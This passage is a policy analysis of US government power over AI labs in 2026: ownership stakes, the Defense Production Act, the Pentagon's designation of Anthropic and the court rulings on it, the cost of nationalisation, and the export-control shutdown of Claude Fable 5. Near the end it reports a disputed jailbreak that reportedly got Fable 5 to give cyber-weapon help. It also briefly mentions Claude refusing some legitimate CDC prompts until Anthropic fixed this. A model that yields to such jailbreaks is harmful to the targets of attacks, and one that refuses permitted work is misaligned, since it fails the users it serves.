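Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Roll Call (2026) noted when he introduced it. It went to committee the same day.

### Owning a company and regulating it

A government that owns shares in a lab has a financial reason to delay safety orders or accept weaker safeguards. Suppose regulators find that a lab's new model could help people attack power grids, and they order the lab to withdraw it, which cuts the lab's value by $200 billion. The government would lose $100 billion if it owned half the lab and $10 billion if it owned 5%. The order may still be right, since an attack could cost far more.

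Governments already have a smaller conflict of this kind because they tax company profits. The economist Dean Baker, whose work Avi-Yonah describes, compares the corporate tax to a partnership in which the government takes 21% of the profit. A large stake would make the conflict much worse, especially if households came to depend on the payments. If a halt to AI development halved the value of Sanders's fund, each person's payment would fall from about $1,000 to about $500.

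A government that owns part of only one lab has a further reason to treat that lab's rivals badly. OpenAI wanted other labs to hand over similar stakes, which would reduce this problem. But the government would still have a reason to protect the labs it partly owned from new competitors. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) also noted that a stake would give the government an interest in any decision to limit the release of an OpenAI model. OpenAI made the offer days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model.

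To manage these conflicts, Sanders's bill would give the shares to a separate commission with a duty to promote public safety. It would also forbid the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* doubts that anyone could enforce this, because the fund's directors at every company would have the same goals. The rule could also prevent the commission from slowing all the labs down together, which many safety advocates want. A lab's other shareholders could argue that voting for a joint slowdown was coordinating competitors.

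A golden share would avoid most of the financial conflict, because the government could block a decision without owning a large part of the company. Avi-Yonah recommends one for each leading lab. But a golden share would not raise money for the public, and a president could use the veto to demand political favours from a lab. Congress could limit that risk by listing the decisions the government may block and letting the lab appeal to a court.

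## Can a government force a lab to work for it?

A government can give a lab orders without owning any part of it. The main American law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Instead of carrying out the threat, he labelled the company a security risk and told the military's suppliers to stop doing business with it. The resulting court battle was still going on in late November.

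### What the Defense Production Act allows

When the Pentagon attaches a priority rating to an order under the Defense Production Act, the company must normally accept it and fill it before its other orders. The company still charges its usual price, and the act protects it from damages if other customers' orders arrive late as a result. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. In 2020 the first Trump administration used ratings eighteen times to channel raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

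Allocation is a much stronger power. The president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. A president might use it to order data centres to set aside part of their computing power for a defence project. But presidents have barely used allocation since the 1950s, so judges have had little chance to define its limits. The CSET paper recommends reserving allocation for emergencies, such as a war or a rival country's sudden breakthrough in AI.

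The act also provides financial aid for production that national defence needs. This aid includes purchases, which the Pentagon has cited to justify buying shares in companies. "National defence" has become a broad term. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refining, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute critique, Grabow (2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. A president could use the same power to help pay for the chip factories and power plants that labs need.

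Finally, the act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to make AI developers report on their training of very large models, the security of the weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Republicans called it overreach, and Trump cancelled it in January 2025. A later president could bring it back without a new law if the act were still in force.

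Congress had extended the Defense Production Act only through September 2026, but it does not seem to have lapsed. Trump invoked it again on 22 October to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

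That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use".

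The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that in December the company had suggested officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

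### Could the act have forced Anthropic to comply?

Whether a government can force a lab to work for it depends on what the government demands, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the analysis in Lawfare the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which makes his concessions to the government more persuasive.

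The government could ask for the same Claude that other customers use but demand to be served first. Rozenshtein considers this power well established. A priority order could be expensive for a lab that is short of computing power. If the Pentagon suddenly needed a tenth of its capacity, the lab would have to either delay other customers or pay extra for chips at short notice.

Hegseth probably wanted Anthropic to supply Claude without usage limits. The government could argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract says, because its weights and abilities do not change. Regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president set "such conditions" as he considers necessary.

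Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them, so the government would be demanding a new product. Rozenshtein quotes another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, who says neither side has "a slam dunk", but he thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. It also emerged in court that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude or technically enforce the two limits, which exist only in the contract. That makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that removing them would create a different product.

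**Retraining the model.** A model can still refuse requests after limits are removed from a contract, because developers also train models to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If a lab would not cooperate, the government might order it to train a model without those refusals.

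Rozenshtein thinks this would look much more like a demand for a new product. Some agencies believe the act lets them order things a company does not normally make, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The major questions doctrine supports his view. The government's best reply is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

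The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could argue that choosing how a model behaves is expression, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from forcing it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some choices that companies make through algorithms, but has not decided whether training a model is one of them.

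Even if the government won in court, it might not get a good model, because researchers who object to the work could do it slowly or badly without openly breaking the law. The government could more easily pay a willing lab.

### Two designations and two court cases

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, which would have stopped a business that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

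Anthropic received formal notices of its designation as a supply chain risk on 4 March. It was the first American company to receive this designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the newer law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

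| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation and the orders of 27 February | The designation |
| First ruling | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
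| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the Pentagon's own explanation, a four-page memo that said the risk had increased because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and never called it a supply-chain risk.

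Lin also found that the government had violated due process, because it gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond and showed no emergency that would justify skipping them. The designation broke the 2010 law too. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin did not think a company became an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work.

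The Pentagon changed its account of the danger during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, the Pentagon argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could do the same, and that the Pentagon had no particular reason to suspect Anthropic.

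Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to stop using Claude, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, still thought she had conceded too little to the military. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not justify stopping the bootmaker from using Claude. The government admitted in court that no law authorised that part of Hegseth's order.

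A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the Pentagon's new name for itself. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems, or in contractors' work on them, created a risk covered by the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

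The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ. The 2018 law covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation. It attributed the designation to the contract terms Anthropic refused rather than its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

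There is evidence for both explanations. Amodei had criticised military uses of AI long before February, yet the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. But the Pentagon first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public, and it kept negotiating after supposedly concluding that the company was too dangerous. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for a decision to remove Claude from military systems, but Lin's is much more convincing for the ban on all business with Anthropic, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect those systems.

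On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

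### Why a weak designation can still be a strong threat

A designation hurts a lab mainly through its customers. Suppose a defence contractor earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and spends $2 million on Claude. If its lawyers see even a 1% chance that using Claude will cost it the Pentagon's business, the expected loss is $5 million a year. Switching to a rival model is safer, and the contractor has no reason to wait for a judge to decide whether the designation is legal.

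Customers reacted in this way. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, according to Judge Lin's order. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

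After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require that, but a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a military project. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision makes more kinds of conduct count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what is safe.

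Officials can also enforce a ban without writing it down. The Pentagon has wide discretion over which contractors it hires, so it could quietly pass over companies that work with Anthropic, and a company that lost a bid would struggle to prove that this was the reason. Labs also depend on the same government for other permissions. In June, for example, an export order restricted one of Anthropic's models.

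The DPA can work as a threat in the same way. Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth only needed to make the threat credible enough to change what companies did, not to win in court. By late February other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. They may simply have wanted the contracts, so this is weak evidence that they acted out of fear. But each lab that agreed made it easier for the Pentagon to punish one that did not.

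Anthropic's value rose despite the pressure, from $380 billion in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), to $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. The government told Lin that the company's rising value showed it had not suffered serious harm. She answered that her own court had suspended the measures after four weeks. Anthropic could also withstand the pressure because most of its customers had nothing to do with the Pentagon. A smaller lab that depended on federal contracts might have given in before a judge could help it.

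The government also weakened its threat by continuing to seek and use Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

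## Could a government take over a lab completely, and would it be able to run it?

Nationalisation would take a lab away from its owners, which an order under the Defense Production Act does not do. The US government took over railways, coal mines and arms factories during the world wars, and Congress could do the same to a lab if it paid the owners. Keeping the lab at the frontier afterwards would be much harder, because the researchers could leave.

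### A president needs Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills as steelworkers were about to strike. He told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

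Later courts have relied mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which divides presidential actions into three groups:

1. The president acts with Congress's approval. He can then use his own powers and any that Congress has given him, and he usually wins.
2. Congress has neither approved nor refused. The result depends on the circumstances and is hard to predict.
3. The president acts against Congress's wishes. He can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone, and he usually loses.

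Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize private property and Truman had not used any of them. The Court added in its main opinion that Congress had considered in 1947 whether to allow seizures to settle labour disputes, and had decided against it.

A president who seized Anthropic without a new law would probably fall into the third group too. The Defense Production Act originally allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. More recently, the White House asked for explicit authority just to buy shares in companies and did not get it. The government's lawyers would reply that Congress has never refused permission to seize an AI lab, which would put the case in the second group.

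A 1948 law that is still in force might help the US government take over a lab. It lets the president take possession of a "plant, mine, or other facility" if the owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But the law covers orders for "articles or materials", and a lab would argue that access to a model is neither.

Truman lost in court within eight weeks, and the owners got their steel mills back. A court could also order officials to return a lab's offices and bank accounts, but it would struggle to confirm that they had deleted every copy of the model weights. The government could therefore keep a copy even after a court ruled the seizure illegal.

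Congress itself has much more freedom. In 1946 it gave the government sole legal ownership of the material for nuclear weapons and of nearly all the plants that produced it, and companies could not own reactors until 1954. It could order the purchase of every share in a lab, take only the weights and code, or authorise temporary control during a war. The Takings Clause would require the government to pay in each case. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets the phrase as early contingency planning.

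### How earlier takeovers worked

President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, when freight was piling up on its way to the East Coast ports. Congress had passed a law in 1916 that let the president take possession of transport systems in wartime. The railways kept their shareholders and most of their managers, but the managers now answered to Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who made rival lines share tracks and wagons.

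Congress promised each railway its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government returned the railways in March 1920, after federal control had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion. Compensation based on past operating income would give Anthropic's owners nothing, because the company has made operating losses. A court would probably require the government to pay a market rent instead.

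When Britain took over the bank Northern Rock, its shareholders lost their shares permanently. After depositors rushed to withdraw their money in September 2007, the government kept the bank open with tens of billions of pounds in loans and guarantees. In February 2008 Parliament passed a nationalisation law in three days, and the Treasury took every share. It appointed a chairman to run the bank and sold the healthy part to Virgin Money in 2012.

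The law required an independent valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn its support and that the bank could not keep trading. He therefore found the shares worthless, although they had last traded at about 90 pence. The shareholders challenged the law in the British courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost each time.

### What Anthropic would cost

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's shares reached $119.90, which valued the company at $1.57 trillion, according to Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026). That is roughly what the US government spent on Social Security in fiscal 2025. If the government had borrowed that much to buy the company, its 2026 deficit of $1.99 trillion would have been almost 80% larger, although it would have owned a company it could later sell.

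Even this figure may be too low, because it counts only existing shares. A "fully diluted" valuation adds shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees. On the day in November when Anthropic set a price range for its listing, Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, put its maximum value at $1.02 trillion, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, put it at $1.4 trillion. Both used the same price of $78 a share, but the higher figure is the fully diluted value, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, an investor newsletter.

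These reports imply about 13.1 billion existing shares and about 18 billion fully diluted ones. The cost then changes with the share price as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Existing shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November, top of the price range | $78 | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| 19 November, offer price | $83 | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, highest price that day | $114.99 | $1.51 trillion | $2.07 trillion |
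| 3 December | $119.90 | $1.57 trillion | $2.16 trillion |

The actual cost would be somewhere between the last two columns, because the government could subtract what employees would have had to pay for their shares. The government would also have to take the founders' special voting share, and it would take on the company's roughly $895 billion of spending commitments unless it took only the weights and code.

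### The valuation date and the law

The choice of date matters a lot for a company whose price moves this fast. In May a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Counting only existing shares, the government would have saved $480 billion by paying the November offer price instead of the price two weeks later.

American courts generally require the government to pay the market value on the day of the taking. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, warns that the government might still pay much less than Anthropic's target valuation. But shareholders could sue for more than the market price, since a company that buys another usually pays a premium. A premium of 30% would add about $470 billion.

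A government could also lower a lab's price before buying it, for example by blacklisting the lab or restricting its exports. Courts ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking itself. But the owners would have to show that the earlier measures were part of the plan, and officials could say they had acted for security reasons.

European human rights law gives governments more freedom on price. The European Convention on Human Rights normally requires a payment reasonably related to the property's value, but the Strasbourg court accepts less than full market value when a government is pursuing a wider public aim, such as economic reform. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the court upheld Britain's 1977 nationalisation of aircraft makers and shipyards. The government had based the payment on what the shares would have been worth in late 1973 and early 1974, so owners whose companies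 had grown since then got nothing for the growth. Under such a rule, the owners of a lab that had doubled in value every year would lose most of what it was worth.

National constitutions can protect owners better than the convention does. In 1982 France's Constitutional Council ruled that the government's first formula for compensating the owners of banks and industrial groups was unfair, and the government had to raise its offer.

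A takeover would be cheapest after a crash. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders argued in The Guardian that Washington should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors decide the labs are not viable businesses. Schneier and Sanders believe the labs would remain valuable to society even if their business model failed. Such a rescue would resemble Northern Rock's and need much less money for shareholders, but the state would still have to decide whether to honour the labs' contracts for computing power.

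### Would the staff stay?

Officials could easily seize a lab's weights and code and copy them in hours, but the model would soon be out of date. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, former frontier lab engineer jhallard estimates that a seized system would fall behind the best private models within three months.

According to jhallard, labs have no written recipe for making a better model. They depend on a few specialists to judge which experiments to trust and how to fix a training run that has gone wrong. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so these specialists can leave for a rival at any time. Many are already rich and care more about the work's purpose than about another million dollars.

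jhallard expects a slow decline after a forced takeover rather than a mass walkout. People would stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves. Then three or four senior researchers would leave in a month, and their teams would have to reorganise. By the time the government had full control, the frontier would have moved to other companies. This is a thought experiment by one person, who admits that the details are invented.

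Firmer evidence comes from ordinary company takeovers. J. Daniel Kim, a management scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, used census data to follow employees of American high-tech start-ups that larger companies had bought. He found that 33% left within a year, compared with 12% of people the buyers hired in the usual way. The comparison probably exaggerates how many would leave a lab, because some people join start-ups to avoid big companies. But even a loss of 12% could be serious if it included the specialists jhallard describes.

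Past protests at AI companies provide mixed evidence on whether staff would quit if a government took over. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft after the board dismissed him, and he returned within five days. They had job offers from Microsoft and stood to lose money from a planned share sale if OpenAI collapsed. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a Pentagon drone project, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned over it. Google still chose not to renew the contract.

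A government could offer to pay employees to stay. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, but Congress could exempt a state-owned lab from that cap, as it has done for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company whose chief executive earns millions. Paying 500 key researchers $10 million a year each would cost $5 billion, about 0.3% of the purchase price. But the purchase would also turn employees' shares into cash, making it easier for them to leave. The government could delay payment for shares they had not yet earned, but it could not force anyone to work except through a military draft.

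The government could also try to close off the alternatives by taking over every lab. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost at least $2.8 trillion, more than half of a year's federal receipts. It would also have to separate the AI businesses of Google, SpaceX and Meta from the rest of those companies, and researchers could still go abroad.

This problem may shrink as AI does more of the research. jhallard argues that a lab with 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. All the frontier labs are trying to automate their work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build better ones. A government that waited a few years might therefore find a lab easier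 to run, but it would depend more on models whose work fewer people understood, and the lab would probably cost more.

### The debate over a single national project

Some supporters of state control want to merge the leading labs into a single project, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028.

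Security is one reason for a government to take over a lab. Whoever steals the weights of a frontier model gets the result of years of spending, and a government can use armed guards, background checks and counter-intelligence that companies do not have. The Manhattan Project had all of these, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its designs to the Soviet Union. A single project would have fewer copies of the weights to guard, but a spy who got in would find everything in one place.

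A merger would also end the race between American companies. A lab that spends six extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. A single project could do the extra testing without that risk, and its researchers could share safety findings that companies now keep to themselves. But the project would still compete with China, and Chinese leaders might respond to an openly national project by speeding up their own.

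The other main argument is about who should make the decisions. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's founders or Elon Musk.

Opponents think the concentration of power would be worse under the state. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and customers. In a national project, the same limit would be a government policy that officials could change in secret. A president with the only frontier model could also use AI to do work that now needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and civil servants, some of whom would refuse an illegal order. Congress could write limits into the law and give a court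 or an independent board the power to enforce them, but those limits would have to withstand a president who controlled the technology.

The R Street Institute adds that political owners make poor business decisions. It cites OECD reports that state-owned companies suffer from interference and patronage, and notes that the Trump administration has already used its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. It also argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work, so several competing labs will find better ones than a single agency would. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago.

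The US government has some experience of running advanced research. It owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons and pays outside organisations to manage them. A national AI project could similarly hire a lab's existing managers, as Truman did with the steel mills and Wilson with the railways. That would reduce the shortage of expertise, but officials who could not judge the work would still depend on the people whose lab they had taken over.

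At present, the case for several companies under strong common rules is better than the case for a single project. Rules could reduce the pressure to race without giving one president control of everything, and they would not require trillions of dollars. The case for a single project would become much stronger if the companies could not protect their model weights, or if one model became so dangerous that no private owner could safely keep it.

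### Control without ownership

Other researchers predicted in 2024 that Washington would not need a Manhattan Project. They expected it to add one control after another as security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They called this soft nationalisation. Their list of possible controls ranged from reporting rules to seats on company boards, and events since then allow a partial check:

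| Possible control | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Biden required them in 2023; Trump cancelled the requirement in 2025 |
| Government access before release | Voluntary, through a 30-day process created in June 2026 |
| Limits on who may use a model | Imposed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 through an export order |
| Government shares or board seats | OpenAI suggested a 5% stake; early talks in July |
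| Clearances and travel limits for all leading researchers | No general requirement |
| Government allocation of computing power among labs | No general scheme |

The forecast was right that the government would gain influence without buying the labs. The Cairo Review likewise concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way but formal nationalisation is not close. It predicts that officials will first demand information, then set conditions on training and release, and later bring the labs into classified work and give them priority access to chips and power. A complete takeover would probably happen only after a crisis, such as a sudden Chinese breakthrough or the discovery that a lab had trained a dangerous model without officials knowing.

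But government control has not grown as steadily as the forecast implied. Trump removed a reporting rule before his administration started asking for access to new models. The Pentagon also moved away from Anthropic, one of the best labs, after trying to command it. By June it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

The term "soft nationalisation" is also too broad. It would cover drug companies, which must report to officials and get permission to sell their products, though few people would say the state has nationalised them. The term is more useful when officials start choosing what a lab builds, who may buy it and who runs the company. By that standard, the United States has gone some way towards choosing labs' customers, has tried to influence how the military may use their models, and has not interfered in the choice of managers.

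Soft control costs the government little because the government does not have to buy the company. It can also be harder to challenge than a seizure, since a lab that agrees to an informal request has no order to contest in court. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions in 2026 created a licensing system in practice. It wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

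## Can a government withdraw an AI model or block its release?

A lab that sells access to a model can switch it off for everyone within hours, because the weights stay on servers it controls. A government that can give the lab orders can therefore withdraw the model worldwide. The United States did this to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, using export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge sent abroad. No federal law requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model, but OpenAI delayed its next release at the government's request.

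### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional cybersecurity skills, which attackers could also use, and the White House began preparing a review of such models. President Trump signed the resulting Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, but the final version allows 30, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

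The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a process that works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to outside "trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services.
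3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days cover only the government's own look at the model. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have it before the public does. A lab could not sue under the order over a delay, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

Trump's officials wanted to reassure developers that they could still release models without permission, so section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a voluntary process leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. It adds that storing sensitive details about models on federal computers could attract attackers.

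### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in California. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. A wilful violation of export-control law, such as ignoring the letter, can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

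On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American institutions, according to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*.

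The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts so that a model ignores its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help that amounted to a working cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and, according to Sacks, the company refused.

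Anthropic answered that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same weakness. According to Maldonado, Anthropic also said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that produced a harmful result.

Officials presented their evidence orally and did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate a danger that would hurt the company. But the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Officials could reply that only Fable's safeguards had failed. They could have done a lot to settle the argument by testing Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 and announcing the result.

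The shutdown also affected people who had no part in the dispute. Fable 5's users at the time included researchers, businesses and hospitals, as British lawmakers pointed out. Maldonado expects careful customers to respond by dividing their work among several suppliers, which costs them money but protects them if one model becomes unavailable.

### How export controls reached a chatbot

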